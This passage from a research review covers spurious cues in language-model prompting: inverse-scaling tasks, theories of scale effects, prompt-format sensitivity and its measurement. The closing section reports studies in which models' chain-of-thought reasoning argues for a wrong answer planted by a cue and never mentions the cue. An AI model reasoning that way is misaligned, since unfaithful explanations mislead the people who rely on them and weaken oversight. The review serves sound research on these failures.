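| Demonstration | 91% chance of $900 | 9% chance of $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Demonstration | 30% chance of $5 | 70% chance of $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Test item | 94% chance of $50 | 6% chance of $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In the demonstrations, people win every good bet and lose every bad one, so "answer Yes if the person won" fits them as well as the intended rule does. In every test item, the outcome and the expected value disagree, so a model that always follows the outcome scores 0%.

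This prompt indicates the intended rule by asking about the decision, unlike Si and colleagues' ambiguous prompts, which used bare numbers as labels. The crowd workers gave the intended answer to every item they checked. A model that answers based on the outcome is therefore making a mistake, not choosing between two equally good readings.

### Accuracy falls, then recovers

Small models scored about 50%, which is what random guessing would give. Accuracy fell below that level at around 10²² floating-point operations of training compute, and the decline was strong in the Anthropic and DeepMind models. Extra demonstrations raised the Anthropic models' accuracy at each size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones.

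Accuracy can fall with further training as well as with extra parameters. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested eight models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in training. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as parameters and training tokens increased, and it fell faster during training in the larger models.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again as models grew. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on Repetitive Algebra improved steadily. The table gives their results for Hindsight Neglect.

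| PaLM parameters | Training compute, in zettaFLOPs | Original prompt | With one solved test item added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.24 | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 37 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| 62 billion | 290 | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| 540 billion | 2,530 | 88.3% | 84.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter model followed the outcome in 80% of its answers, and the largest did so in about 12%. The 62-billion-parameter model's 44.8% is too close to chance to interpret this way.

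The Pythia models may all be on the falling side of the U. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest took about 22 zettaFLOPs to train, less than the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model at the bottom of the curve.

The last column adds a complete solved item, with its own ten demonstrations and a final question in which the outcome and the expected value disagree. This example raised the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy by almost 18 points but hardly helped the 8-billion-parameter model, which may have been unable to apply the intended rule even when the prompt ruled out the other rule. Adding written reasoning to a solved example helped both models. With this example, the added reasoning raised accuracy from 14.0% to 56.5% for the smaller model and from 61.3% to 90.8% for the larger one.

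OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar reversal. According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

### How much the reversal establishes

PaLM gives better evidence than GPT-4 that scale caused the recovery, because its three larger models were trained on the same amount of data. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 780 billion, so the fall from 46.7% to 20.0% reflects both size and data. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training method, and McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether it belongs in the same series as GPT-3. They also couldn't tell whether the version tested had further training on human feedback.

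Compute alone doesn't predict when the recovery begins. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models still showed strong inverse scaling, although the largest of each used almost twice the compute of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, which had already recovered to near 50%. Comparisons between model families are rough, but another factor, such as the training data, probably also matters.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task". In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is working out whether the person won. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which gives the wrong answer, and large models can do the intended task and ignore the distractor. Wei, Kim and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. But it fits Si and colleagues' finding that the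 base GPT-3 model followed simpler features when the alternative was entailment, which it may have been unable to recognize.

If this explanation is right, the size at which a model stops following a cue depends on how hard the intended task is. The largest PaLM model could ignore the outcome of a simple bet and still follow a similar cue in a problem it couldn't solve. A U-shaped curve on one task therefore doesn't show that a model can ignore spurious cues in general.

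A high score also does not prove that the model calculated expected values. In all three items in the table of bets, the more likely result has the same sign as the expected value, so a model could answer correctly by comparing the two percentages. Bets with a small chance of a very large win would distinguish these strategies.

Repetitive Algebra has a similar ambiguity. The prompt shows nine simple equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, and then a test equation whose answer is again 39. The model chooses between 39 and 35. Copying the most recent answer gives the wrong result, but copying the most frequent one gives the right result without any algebra. PaLM's accuracy rose with model size, from 22.0% to 39.9%, 44.6% and 90.6%. The recency effect was therefore strongest in the smallest PaLM model, which mostly chose the recent answer. Larger GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic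 models, however, did worse than smaller ones.

Recent models have largely solved both tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and most of these models were almost always right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Hindsight Neglect as its example of inverse scaling, but that pattern describes an earlier generation of models. However, the contest's items have been public for years, so they may be in newer models' training data. A new version with different bets and a different cue would be a better test.

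### A model whose size is its rank

The distractor explanation doesn't account for why a larger model should be more sensitive to a prompt. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mathematical answer, aimed mainly at the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more. It analyzes an attention layer simple enough to solve exactly.

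Each input in their model is a list of numbers, or features, and the label is a weighted sum of them, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Every prompt has new weights $w_i$, which the model must infer from the demonstrations. Feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, and features with larger variance count as stronger. (The features are independent here. In general, they are the directions in which the inputs vary independently.) Given $M$ demonstrations and a test input $x_q$, the layer predicts

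$$\hat{y} = \sum_i v_i \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j x_{j,i} \right) x_{q,i}.$$

The bracket averages the product of the label and feature $i$ over the demonstrations. With many demonstrations it approaches $w_i \lambda_i$, so setting $v_i$ to $1/\lambda_i$ would recover the true weight. The model learns the $v_i$ in pretraining and doesn't change them afterward.

Size enters through the rank $r$ of the matrix that compares inputs, which limits how many of the $v_i$ can differ from zero. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ strongest features and ignores the rest. If pretraining prompts contain $N$ demonstrations, the features it keeps have

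$$v_i = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Suppose two features have variances 4 and 1, and $N = 10$. The variances sum to 5, so $v_1 = 10/(44+5) = 0.204$ and $v_2 = 10/(11+5) = 0.625$. A rank-1 model uses only the first feature, while a rank-2 model uses both. Each $v_i$ is below $1/\lambda_i$ because averages over only ten demonstrations are uncertain, so a conservative estimate does better.

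Now add random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ to the demonstrated labels. They increase the expected squared error of the prediction by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M} \sum_{i \le r} (\lambda_i v_i)^2,$$

which is $0.67\sigma^2/M$ for rank 1 and $1.06\sigma^2/M$ for rank 2. The larger model picks up more noise because it estimates an additional weight from the same noisy labels.

But the second feature may also be useful. If both true weights are 1, ignoring the second feature gives the smaller model an error of 1. The larger model recovers most of that feature's contribution, leaving an error of $(1 - 0.625)^2 = 0.14$. The extra noise outweighs this advantage of 0.86 only if $0.39\sigma^2/M > 0.86$, or $\sigma^2/M > 2.2$.

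This calculation ignores another source of error, which is that a few demonstrations won't have exactly the variances and independence that the model expects. Shi and colleagues' full formula includes it, and gives

$$\text{error}_{\text{rank 2}} - \text{error}_{\text{rank 1}} = 0.39 \, \frac{\sigma^2 + 6}{M} - 0.86.$$

So the larger model does worse when $(\sigma^2 + 6)/M$ exceeds 2.2. With one or two demonstrations, this happens even if every label is exact. With 16, it happens only if the noise variance exceeds 29, almost six times the clean labels' variance of 5. In this example, a larger model is more sensitive to noise but usually more accurate.

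Shi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily distracted from a special case in which the additional features have no effect on the label. If the second weight is 0, the larger model gains nothing from the second feature, and its extra error is $0.39(\sigma^2 + 4)/M$, which is always positive. The theory predicts a trade-off between recovering more of the task and picking up more noise, with the outcome depending on whether the extra features matter for the task.

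They reach a similar result with a nonlinear task, parity, in which every feature is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of two of them. Model size here is the number of attention heads. The best small model handles only pairs of features that are common in pretraining, while the best large model has the same heads plus others for rare pairs. With eight features, two of them common, the small model needs four heads and the large one eight. On a task that uses the common pair, both recover the signal, but the expected squared size of the noise is half as large in the small model.

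### From random noise to a consistent cue

Random errors tend to cancel as demonstrations accumulate, but the effect of a planted feature doesn't, because it points the same way in every demonstration. Shi and colleagues don't analyze planted features, but their formula for the prediction can show what effect such features would have.

Suppose the label equals the first feature, and in every demonstration the second feature happens to be half of the first. With many demonstrations, the product of label and feature averages 4 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The rank-1 model predicts $0.82x_1$, and the rank-2 model predicts $0.82x_1 + 1.25x_2$. In an anti-shortcut test where the second feature is minus half of the first, the rank-1 model still predicts $0.82x_1$, but the rank-2 model's prediction shrinks to $0.19x_1$.

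The result changes if the cue is the stronger feature. Suppose the label equals the second feature, and the first feature, the cue, is always exactly twice the second in the demonstrations. The rank-1 model can use only the cue. When the cue reverses in the test, the rank-1 model predicts $-0.82x_2$ and the rank-2 model predicts $-0.19x_2$. Both have the wrong sign, but the rank-2 prediction is much closer to the truth. A larger model therefore relies more on weak cues that a small model would ignore, and less on strong cues that keep a small model from using anything else. A sentence planted at the end of a review could be either kind of cue, depending on how prominent it is to the model. Neither the theory nor Tang and colleagues' experiments measured that prominence.

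Flipped labels are a more basic problem for the theory. In the linear model, reversing the sign of every demonstrated label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the rank. Small models should therefore follow fully flipped labels as completely as large ones, but Jerry Wei and colleagues found that small models mostly didn't. In the theory, a small model has no semantic prior to rely on instead, because the weights in pretraining are as likely to be positive as negative. Randomly flipping only some of the labels is closer to the noise the theory describes.

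Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations and a rising share of flipped labels. The larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as that share rose, while the smaller ones changed little and seldom fell below chance. This agrees with the earlier flipped-label results but doesn't favor the noise theory over the simpler explanation that small models rely on their prior.

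In a second experiment that bears more directly on the theory, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, taken from a set of math problems, to a film review and measured last-layer attention between the label and each sentence. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models cover more features. However, the experiment compares only two models, and attention to a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence changed the answer.

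Rank is also a narrow measure of model size. Larger language models usually have more layers and training data as well as larger matrices, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't extend easily to real transformers.

### Depth instead of rank

A later theory, which uses depth as its measure of size, reaches the opposite conclusion. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, studied how true but misleading statements can change an answer. In their example, three sizes of GPT-2 complete a sentence about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport, and without added context all three answer "tennis". Repeating a statement that he is not good at basketball eventually changes the answer to "basketball", after 2 repetitions for the 12-layer model, 8 for the 24-layer model and 11 for the 36-layer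 model. Deeper models also needed more repetitions on average across four kinds of prompts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also use linear attention in their theory, but the weights in pretraining cluster around a typical direction, which gives the model prior knowledge. Each layer acts like one step of gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. The model starts from its prior knowledge and adjusts it to fit the demonstrations. In the test, the prompt repeats one misleading example many times. The example's input is very similar to the test input but lies just across the boundary between the classes, so its correct label is the opposite one. They prove that a well-trained deeper model resists such examples better because it makes finer adjustments at each step.

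The three GPT-2 models differ in overall size as well as depth, so the Nadal example can't show that depth is responsible. The example also uses an association that larger models may know better. But the theory includes the conflict between prior knowledge and context that Shi and colleagues' version lacks, and its misleading examples all push in the same direction, as a planted cue does.

The two theories don't strictly contradict each other, since in one a larger model has more features in a single layer and in the other it has more layers. But if greater depth makes a model keep its prior for longer, larger models should be slower to adopt flipped labels, and Jerry Wei and colleagues found the reverse in PaLM. Examples that are true but misleading may work differently from labels that contradict the prior. Testing this would require models that vary in depth and width separately, with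 both kinds of example in otherwise identical prompts.

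## From 2023: prompt formatting and the dispute over how it is measured

A prompt's format is the same in every demonstration, so it can't be associated with one label as a planted word can. A colon after "Passage" tells a model nothing about the task, yet removing it can change the answer. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that the choice of template affects results. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, reported accuracy differences of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers.

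### A grammar of equivalent formats

To vary the format without changing the meaning, Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar. A field has a descriptor $d$ such as "Passage", a separator $s$ such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with a connector $c$, such as a line break or two vertical bars:

$$\text{field} = f(d)\; s\; [\text{text}], \qquad \text{format} = X_1\, c\, X_2\, c \cdots c\, X_n.$$

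The function $f$ changes only capitalization. Lists of options also have a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper, such as parentheses. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so "Passage" may become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Further rules exclude combinations that people are unlikely to write.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction and one or five demonstrations, and the choice and order of the demonstrations stayed fixed while the format changed. In one task, the model sorts a stereotype in a short passage into one of four types: gender, profession, race or religion. These were two of the formats:

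```
passage:[text]
answer:[text]

passage [text]
answer [text]
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. In another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

### Searching for the best and worst format

The grammar allows too many formats to test them all, and accuracy doesn't change smoothly enough between similar formats to search them by starting from one and making small improvements. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of chains, the same proportion as would be expected for three numbers in random order.

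Their search procedure, FormatSpread, instead treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts:

1. Draw a random sample of formats and give each the same starting estimate, based on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. For each format, draw a random accuracy from its current estimate.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples, and update its estimate.
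4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until half the budget is spent, then use the other half to look for the worst format by testing the one with the lowest draw.

The estimated accuracy of a format with $S$ correct answers out of $N$ is the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha + S, \beta + N - S)$, where $\beta$ is 5 and $\alpha$ depends on the original format's accuracy. If that accuracy is 50%, $\alpha$ is also 5. The estimate then averages 77% for a format that gets 18 of its first 20 examples right, and 43% for one that gets 8 right. The second format will rarely have the highest draw, so the search tests it on few more examples until it starts looking for the worst format.

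FormatSpread estimates the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread on average, while dividing the budget equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by 4 points. FormatSpread needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

### Typical and extreme spreads

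The 76-point difference came from LLaMA-2-13B and is far from typical. The table shows the spreads in percentage points.

| Models | Formats per task | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon models | 10 | 7.5 | Over 70 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, one demonstration | 320 | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 320 | 6.4 | 56.2 |

A spread depends on the two most extreme formats, so it grows as researchers try more formats. Going from 10 formats to 20 raised it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. This is one reason the 70-billion-parameter model's figures are so high, and the top two rows of the table are not a fair comparison of models. The standard deviation is less affected by extremes. For LLaMA-2-7B, it was about 4 points across 500 formats on the median task.

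When the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats is small, part of it is noise. Accuracy measured on 1,000 examples has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. If ten equally good formats were each tested on different examples, the best and worst would differ by up to about 5 points on average. Sclar and colleagues used the same examples for every format, which should remove much of this noise. Noise can't plausibly explain a 70-point gap, but the median gap of 7.5 points is still less striking than it looks.

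### Size, demonstrations and instruction tuning

Sclar and colleagues concluded that the spread remains in larger models, with more demonstrations and after instruction tuning. With five demonstrations, LLaMA-2-70B still had a spread of at least 31 points on a quarter of the tasks. But they compared only one and five demonstrations, and their evidence on instruction tuning is mainly a comparison of Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version.

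Sclar and colleagues found a much smaller median spread for GPT-3.5 than for LLaMA-2-70B. They found this even though they had to score GPT-3.5 by matching its written text, a method that had produced larger spreads than probability scoring in the open models. GPT-3.5 was therefore probably less sensitive to format, but its training differs from LLaMA-2's in too many ways to identify the reason.

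A good format for one model is often a poor one for another. When one format beat another in LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so in the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The choice of format can therefore change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different format.

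### Answers that the scoring program can't read

Measured accuracy can fall even when the model's answer hasn't changed. The scoring program may be unable to find an answer in the model's text, or the probabilities of the label words may poorly predict what the model would write.

A model can appear very sensitive to prompt format when the scoring program cannot read its answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven question-answering benchmarks, using five "wrappers" that ask for the answer in different forms. One asks for the answer alone, another for a JSON object (a structured text format that programs can read), and a third for reasoning followed by an answer. For each model and benchmark, Mehta subtracted the lowest accuracy across the wrappers from the highest, and did the same for parseability, the share of outputs in which the scoring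 program found a valid answer. The table gives the average ranges in percentage points.

| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the wrapper asked for JSON without any markdown, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs with a markdown code fence, which marks a block of code. The program could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Because an unreadable answer counts as wrong,

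$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parseability} \times \text{accuracy among readable answers}.$$

Phi-4 was therefore right in about a quarter of the few answers that the program could read, and readers can infer almost nothing from the score about whether its other answers were correct. The formula also prevents accuracy from exceeding parseability, so part of the 0.83 correlation that Mehta reports between the two comes from the scoring rule itself.

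Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves a model almost no room to reason before answering. A higher limit might have produced much smaller ranges. An unreadable answer is a real failure for someone whose software needs valid JSON, but the model has failed to follow an output instruction, which isn't evidence that format changed its judgment.

Mehta mentions no demonstrations, which would normally show a model what form the answer should take. Sclar and colleagues did include them, and parsing still mattered. When they scored generated text instead of probabilities, median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was above 0.93 in the two Falcon models and between 0.64 and 0.76 in the smaller LLaMA-2 models. Parsing can't explain the spreads under probability scoring, however, because that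 method always selects one of the valid answers.

### When label probabilities mislead

Hua and colleagues tested a different weakness of probability scoring on four small open models and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), using six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models first by the probabilities of the answer options and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written answers. Gemini was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

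On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, which means the best and worst of the twelve templates were at most about 2.5 points apart.

The templates' wording may explain why the probabilities were misleading. Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates ask for a reply in a set form, such as "The answer is [choice]." A model that follows this instruction starts with "The" instead of a letter, which can cause the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers described in the first section.

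Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means two templates rank the models identically. For the last column, human annotators checked Gemma-2's written answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The column gives the share of questions on which they reached the same verdict, right or wrong, for all twelve templates.

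| Benchmark | Rank correlation, probabilities | Rank correlation, judge | Same verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, where scoring with a model judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8, so better models don't explain the improvement. A model judge isn't essential either, because on MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

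It seems unlikely that the judge hid real differences by being too lenient. Its verdicts agreed closely with the human annotators' on most benchmarks, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

In Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task, the better format also depended on the scoring method. Under probability scoring, the format without colons scored 82.6% and the format with colons scored 4.3%. When they scored the text the model wrote, the format with colons scored 61.2% and the format without them scored 33.2%. One possible explanation is spacing. After "answer:" with no space, a model may be more likely to write a space before the label. Text matching ignores that space, but the probability of the label without it could be misleadingly low.

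The 4.3% could also reflect label bias. With four possible answers, random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have favored wrong labels systematically. A model that gave one rare label nearly every time could score this low. Sclar and colleagues' probability scoring didn't correct for label bias, so calibration might have reduced some of the spreads.

There is strong evidence that probability scoring exaggerates sensitivity in instruction-tuned models. But Hua and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to few-shot prompting, because only their MATH prompts contained demonstrations, and those demonstrations changed between templates. In Sclar and colleagues' prompts, the format also applies to the demonstrations, so it could affect how well the model matches them with the test input. Most of the models in that study had no instruction tuning, which makes them less likely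 to start an answer with a polite sentence. Having a judge grade written answers to few-shot prompts in FormatSpread's formats would test the disagreement directly.

### Answers that really change

Some answers change with the prompt template even when scoring is better. Hua and colleagues' annotators found that at least one template changed whether Gemma-2 was right on 14% of ARC-Challenge questions, 20% of OpenbookQA questions and 48% of the graduate-level GPQA questions. The annotators rarely disagreed with one another on these benchmarks. Gemma-2 generated its answers without random sampling, so chance during generation can't explain the changes.

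Average accuracy can be very stable despite this, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose that, for each new template, a model has an independent 50% chance of answering correctly on each of 140 questions out of 1,000, and always gives the same answers to the rest. Its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, close to Gemma-2's 0.5. A small standard deviation therefore shows that no template is much better than the others, but the model's answers may still depend on the template.

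Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured changes in the answers themselves. They compared questions that have a correct answer with survey questions about political views and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For question $i$, with $n_i(y)$ as the number of prompt variants that led to answer $y$ and $N_i$ as the number of valid variants, consistency is

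$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}.$$

For example, if eight of ten variants lead to the same answer, consistency is 0.8. Before counting, Kamal and colleagues converted different labels for the same option to a common form, so that "1" and "A" wouldn't count as different answers.

| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Questions about views and values |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
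| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different spacing, separators, casing or layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |

Changes in layout affected the answers more than paraphrasing did, especially on survey questions. Kamal and colleagues suggest that when there is no correct answer, a model may treat small changes in presentation as hints about how to respond. The response scale could also contribute, because moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as moving from "agree" to "disagree".

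Reordering the options produced the lowest consistency, but those figures are harder to interpret. Kamal and colleagues don't clearly explain whether they converted the reordered letters back to the options they stood for. Without that step, a model that always chose the same option would appear inconsistent because the option's letter had changed.

These two studies provide good evidence that a prompt's format affects individual answers, mostly for prompts without demonstrations. They don't establish that format makes models much less accurate.

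### The separator between demonstrations

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between demonstrations. They tried 30 separators, including the usual line break, a comma and a hash sign, on four instruction-tuned open models. The table shows the difference between the best and worst separators in percentage points, calculated from their full results.

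| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help. The larger Llama model had a smaller spread on two of the three benchmarks but a much larger one on CommonsenseQA, so the spread didn't shrink consistently with size. Mehta's largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, was by far the least sensitive of the four in that study. It was also the only Qwen model, so the effects of its size and its training can't be separated.

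A single unusual character accounts for some of these spreads. Gemma-2 scored 65% on CommonsenseQA when a question mark separated the demonstrations, and between 79% and 81% with every other separator. But most of the MMLU spreads aren't due to one outlier. Gemma-2's MMLU accuracy was 31% with a question mark, and it was also below 40% with seven other separators.

Su and colleagues scored the open models by probability, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B scored between 42% and 48% in Su and colleagues' tests but averaged 83% when Hua and colleagues used a judge to score its written answers. The prompts also differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that scoring by probability substantially understates what the model can do.

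Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o on its written answers because they had no access to its probabilities. Its MMLU accuracy ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%, a wider spread than any of the open models had on that benchmark. Only two separators, the question mark and the colon, gave less than 61%. They had to write a new parser because the original did not read GPT-4o's answers correctly, so the two low scores may include unreadable answers as well as wrong ones.

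Their better evidence that separators affect how a model uses demonstrations comes from tasks the model can't do without demonstrations. In one, the model sorts bank customers' requests into classes with arbitrary names such as "class_00". Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy varied between about 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. In another, the model finds a key in a list and returns its value, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% across separators.

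Su and colleagues also measured how much the correct key contributed to the model's output in the lookup task. The key's score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces, which supports the idea that a clear boundary helps the model find the relevant demonstration. If so, formatting affects task learning more directly than the multiple-choice results can show, because a model that already knows the answer to an exam question doesn't need the demonstrations. But the measurement compares only two separators in one model, and it doesn't establish that the change in score caused the change in accuracy.

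### How prompts with the same meaning diverge

LLaMA-2-7B still holds information about a prompt's format just before it produces an answer. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's final internal state at that point. On each of 31 tasks, the classifier was at least 98% accurate at identifying which of ten formats a prompt had used. This result doesn't show that the format affects the answer.

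Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to connect the two. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the internal states at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $y$ be the correct answer. If the states are close together, the difference in the answer's log-probability is approximately limited by

$$|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

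The first factor on the right measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If either factor were close to zero, the prompts would give nearly the same probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The first factor fell, but not by enough to offset this, so the limit rose.

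Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier that maps pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models don't cluster prompts with the same meaning, and so must learn each wording separately.

The comparison isn't quite fair. For the image classifier, they scaled every state to length one before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language model, because its distance was 70. Internal states usually get longer in later layers, so two states can move apart even if their directions become more similar. A high limit also allows a large difference in probability but doesn't require one, and the approximation is doubtful when the states are far apart.

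Liu and Chu also provide more direct evidence. When they forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity consistently fell, so the difference between the states carries some of the effect. However, making the states equal would be expected to make the outputs more alike whatever caused the difference. They tested only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Remedies specific to formatting

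Sclar and colleagues recommend that people comparing models report the range of accuracy across several plausible formats instead of one figure. Someone building a single application may need only one format that works well. If a program has to read the output, the software that generates the text can block any token that would break the required format. Mehta recommends this but didn't test it. Blocking tokens would prevent unreadable answers but wouldn't make the answers themselves more consistent.

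The choice of separator can help too. On average, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 did best with line breaks, and Qwen2.5 7B did best with exclamation marks. Line breaks are the usual choice, but on MMLU, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate with them than its average across separators.

Su and colleagues also added a line to the prompt that names the separator. This raised average accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. For Llama-3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA, the average rose from 52.2% to 77.8%, and the gap between the best and worst separator shrank from 40.0 to 17.9 points. However, the gap narrowed in only five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, it widened from 29.1 to 46.4 points even though average accuracy nearly doubled.

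Training on varied formats seems a more general solution, but Su and colleagues' test of it was inconclusive. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on an instruction dataset, once with the usual line breaks in its conversation template and once with random separators instead. They report that the random separators didn't help, and suggest this was because the training data contained no demonstrations.

There was also little sensitivity left to remove. After ordinary fine-tuning, the best and worst separators differed by only 1.2 points on MMLU and about 2 points on the other two benchmarks. Su and colleagues give no results for the model before fine-tuning, so ordinary instruction tuning may have made it robust, or it may never have been very sensitive. A more useful experiment would start with a model whose scores vary widely across formats, train it on few-shot prompts in many formats, and test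 it on formats left out of training.

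## From 2023: cues when models reason first, and training models to ignore them

Most of the experiments described so far asked models for an immediate answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning first, which might help it recognize that a cue is irrelevant. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one of their tests, as described in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the answer to every multiple-choice question in the demonstrations was "(A)". On a new question, models wrote reasoning that supported "(A)" and did not mention the pattern.

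This prompt is an extreme case of majority label bias. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports a similar test with the letter D, in which outputs leaned further towards D as more demonstrations had D as their answer. Turpin and colleagues also found that a model's argument can change to fit the favoured letter.

Chua and colleagues found that the always-"(A)" prompt influenced GPT-3.5 too little to measure, so they used more conspicuous cues. In one prompt, a black square marked the correct option in every demonstration and a wrong option in the test question. GPT-3.5 chose the marked wrong option 64.2% of the time, up from 12.5% without any cue, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%. Chua and colleagues read 55 of the responses that followed the square and found no mention of it.

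Another prompt included the test question itself as a demonstration with a wrong label, along with an instruction to ignore incorrect labels. One question asked what would produce stronger economic growth. The correct answer was investment tax credits, but the demonstration was labeled with a falling stock of capital goods. GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock could mean businesses were investing in more efficient technology. Chua and colleagues reviewed 363 GPT-3.5 responses to exam questions and found that 27.2% argued coherently for the wrong answer a cue had suggested. Someone who saw only the reasoning would have trouble spotting the cue's influence.

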